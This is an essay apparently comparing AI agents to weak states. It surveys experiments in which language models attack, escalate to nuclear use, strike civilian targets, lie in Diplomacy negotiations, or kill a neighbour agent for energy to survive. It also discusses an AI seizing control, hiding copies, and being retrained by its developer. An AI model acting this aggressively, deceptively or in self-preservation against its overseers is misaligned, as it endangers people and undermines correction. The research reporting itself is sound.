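The ability to inspect intentions could be the most important difference between AIs and states. In 1938 Czechoslovakia had no way to verify whether the Sudetenland was really Hitler's last demand. If researchers learned to read an AI's goals reliably, a bounded-goal agent could prove that it wanted only one car and had no plans to grow, which would remove much of the reason to attack it. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni suggests that AIs may be able to make binding commitments that humans can't, and that tools for reading their internal workings could let others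 verify those commitments. For example, an AI could commit to accept a fair division but fight if the other side demanded more.

Such inspection isn't yet possible, and Saklakov argues that working out whether a complex AI would gain by seizing control may take more computing power than anyone has. Inspection could also expose the AI's defences, including the location of any hidden copies. And it wouldn't protect the AI from its developer, who could confirm that it wanted only a red car and then retrain it to want something else.

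To feel secure, the weak AI would need to know the intentions of the stronger side too. It might be able to inspect a stronger AI, if that AI allowed it. It could not inspect a human government in the same way, so it would have to judge the government by its record, as small states do.

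## How language models act in simulated security conflicts

Researchers can't yet reliably determine an AI's goals, but they can place language models in simulated conflicts and record their choices. In some experiments, a model advises a government. In others, it plays a country or an unnamed agent in a game, and in a few it has a simulated life that it can lose. A model may act differently in each setting. An adviser risks nothing by recommending war, and a player may attack only because that is how to win the game.

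### Attack or do nothing

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, tested the security dilemma in a very simple form. In each period, two agents running on the same model choose at the same moment whether to attack or do nothing. The game ends as soon as either attacks. The instructions rank the possible results for each agent, from best to worst:

1. It attacks while the other does nothing.
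2. Both do nothing.
3. Both attack.
4. It does nothing while the other attacks.

In any single period, attacking is better whatever the other agent does. But an attack ends the game, so no further peaceful periods can follow.

Games could last at most ten periods, but the basic version told the agents only that the number of periods was unknown. A second version added a third player, another told the agents about the limit, and another let them post public messages. Four models each played every version 20 times, for 320 games in all. The table shows how many ended in war.

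| Model | Basic version | Three players | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

The choice of model mattered at least as much as the rules, except when the agents knew when the game would end. A single game changes a model's percentage by five points, so small differences, such as the one between GPT-5's 95% and 100%, mean little.

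The agents also wrote down their reasons. GPT-5 typically argued that attacking ruled out the worst result and might bring the best one. Sonnet held back to see whether the other agent would cooperate, and later wrote that a single gain was not worth ending a long run of peace. When the agents knew the end date, many used backward induction. They reasoned that both sides should attack in period 10, the last period, because there was no future peace to protect. Keeping the peace in period 9 therefore couldn't secure peace in period 10, so both should attack in period 9 too, and so on back to the start. Three quarters of these wars began in the first period.

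These explanations may not describe what caused the choices. Backward induction is a standard textbook argument, so the models may partly have been recognising a familiar exercise.

Some of the extra wars among three players happened because there was one more player who might attack. If every agent had decided independently and been as ready to attack as in the basic version, about 71% of the three-player games would have ended in war. The actual figure was 81.3%, so the agents also seem to have become more aggressive. They wrote more often in their notes about the danger that somebody would strike first.

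First-period wars fell from 51 in the basic version to 33 in the version with messages, even though agents could not read each other's messages until later periods. Nearly all the wars in both versions began in period 1, so most of the improvement must have come from agents knowing they would be able to communicate, and little from what they wrote. Some agents did use the messages well. GPT-5, for example, proposed that anyone planning to attack should announce it one round ahead.

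All the players were equally strong, so the experiment doesn't show what a weak agent would do. No player could offer a concession, find a protector or raise the losses an attacker would suffer. The ranking also gives every agent a reason to want conquest. A bounded-goal agent that already had what it needed would rank peace first and attack only if it feared being attacked.

This difference also affects what a time limit does. In Saklakov's model, a short time limit makes an AI less inclined to seize control, but in Chupilkin's game, war broke out every time the agents knew when the game would end. The reasoning that leads to war starts from the temptation to attack in the last period, and an agent that prefers peace to conquest doesn't have that temptation. It might still attack if it mistook its neighbour for a conqueror.

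### Crises between unequal players

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 nuclear crisis games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models led two rival superpowers, one of which had better technology but weaker conventional forces. Each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and then privately chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

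Eight of the available actions were concessions, and no model chose any of them, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting positions, which made up 6.9% of choices. Finland, by contrast, gave up land in March 1940 while it still had an army to bargain with.

The design of the games may explain part of this behavior. Every game had a winner, while a real small state can lose land and still count its survival as a success. In some scenarios, a player also read that its opportunity might not come again, or that it could lose its allies by backing down. And the side with the weaker army still had nuclear weapons, which most small states lack.

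Threats worked poorly, with opponents de-escalating only 25% of the time after a nuclear threat or strike. Restraint helped only when the opponent was also cautious. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, despite having the larger nuclear arsenal, because its opponents learned that it was unlikely to use those weapons. When it played against itself in a dispute over an alliance, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, although one slowly lost territory.

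GPT-5.2 won six of eight games with a deadline, some by escalating suddenly against opponents that had predicted more restraint. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios from those without, so the deadline may not fully explain the result. Still, a rival that had observed GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have badly misjudged how it would play with a deadline.

A game based on the Greenland dispute comes closer to a small state's position. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) assigned eight models to play the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada over five rounds. They counted military posturing, economic pressure, aggressive statements and threats to leave an alliance as escalation. The table gives the escalation rates for games in English.

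| What the instructions emphasised | Escalatory actions |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 10.7% |
| Possible American coercion | 28.6% |
| International law and Greenland's right to self-determination | 10.9% |

All eight models escalated more when the instructions emphasised coercion. But the figures combine all six roles, so the increase could come from the United States making threats, from Denmark resisting them, or from both. The law and coercion instructions were also tested separately, so the low escalation rate under the legal wording doesn't show that an appeal to law would calm a crisis after threats had begun.

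Another problem with the data is that, by the study's own classification, 317 of the 2,572 English games came from a mock program rather than a real model. None of the Danish or Chinese games clearly came from a real model, yet they include 49 of the 58 games in which the United States peacefully won concessions from Denmark or Greenland. Adl and Williams therefore have little evidence about when a weaker ally makes concessions.

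### Alliances and elimination in Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy is a better test of alliances. Seven powers negotiate, often in private, and then all move at once. Nothing forces them to keep their promises, and a power that loses all its territory is out of the game.

In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had a range of models each play 20 games of Diplomacy as France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small model. A model's score depended on how long it survived, how much territory it held and, if it won, how early. Other powers usually became less friendly towards a player as its army grew, much as balancing theory would predict.

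OpenAI's o3 built a large army while staying on good terms with the other players. It beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points when the players could not negotiate, but by only 0.65 points when they could, and the smaller lead could easily be due to chance. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3 became reluctant to take territory from its friends. If they are right, a weak player could gain some safety by befriending a strong player before the strong one attacks.

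They also tested whether a model playing Turkey, which all the other powers regarded as an enemy, could change their minds in one phase of negotiations. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. But a single small model, Mistral-Small, played all the other powers, and success meant only that one of them stopped calling Turkey an enemy. The experiment didn't test whether they would then have left Turkey alone.

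A player's aggression also depended heavily on its instructions. At first, 58.9% of Mistral-Small's orders were for a unit to stay where it was. The researchers considered most of these orders wasted and rewrote the instructions to urge attacks, which reduced the share to 24.1%. With the new instructions, Devstral-Small won nine out of ten games as France, up from three. A model that seems to favor defense may therefore stop doing so when someone changes a few paragraphs of its instructions.

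### Advice to governments

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested what seven models thought states should do in 400 situations written by experts, 100 of them about alliances. In one, a rising power is building up its forces, and a neighbour must decide whether to resist or support it. The researchers put different countries into the same situation to see whether the advice changed.

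Every alliance question offered a choice between balancing and one alternative, which was bandwagoning, buck-passing (leaving other states to deal with the threat), or seeking more power. All seven models recommended balancing most often, and they differed little from one another.

The design favours this result. If the three alternatives appeared equally often, a model that answered at random would recommend balancing 50% of the time and each alternative about 17% of the time. The ranking of the alternatives is a little more informative. Seeking power was usually the least common advice, although Qwen2 72B was an exception when it advised China, the United States or India. Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended buck-passing more often than the other models did.

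The benchmark is of little use to a small state because its main comparisons are between the United States, China, Britain, Russia and India, which can often balance against rivals by building up their own forces. The scores are also out of date. Jensen and colleagues tested the commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in December 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced them.

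Later work has focused more on the use of force than on the choice of allies. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 crisis simulations to see which targets models would strike. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers escalation, the spread of nuclear weapons and arms control. It is still unclear whether today's models would recommend that a small state balance. Even a clear answer would be weak evidence about how a model would protect itself, since an adviser doesn't suffer the consequences of bad advice.

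### When the agent can die

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) simulated agents that live on a grid and use energy at every step, whether or not they move. An agent that runs out of energy dies. Agents can give energy to a neighbour, or kill the neighbour and take its energy. The instructions describe these rules without telling the agent to stay alive.

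In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no way to find more. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The Claude and GPT-4.1 models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. These percentages are consistent with six trials per model, so a different result in one trial would change a model's percentage by almost 17 points.

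When the instructions described the situation as a game, GPT-4o's rate fell to 16.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. The two agents were again equally strong, so the test can't show whether a weaker agent would flee, plead or strike first.

In another test, an agent was told to fetch treasure. GPT-4o always obeyed when the path was safe, but only 33.3% of the time when it led through deadly poison. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed even then. An AI that wanted only to keep a car red should act like these three models if its own destruction would secure the car, but like GPT-4o if the car still needed the AI to guard it.

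The model loses nothing when its agent dies on the grid, because the same model can run the next trial. Claude 3 Opus had something closer to a real stake in the experiment where it could earn real money for causes it chose, but it faced no rival or danger.

The larger simulations by Masumori and Ikegami also gave some evidence of how agents behave when they have enough energy. GPT-4.1-mini agents mostly settled down once they had plenty of energy and the population had reached its limit, while GPT-4o agents in the same world kept exploring even though they didn't need to.
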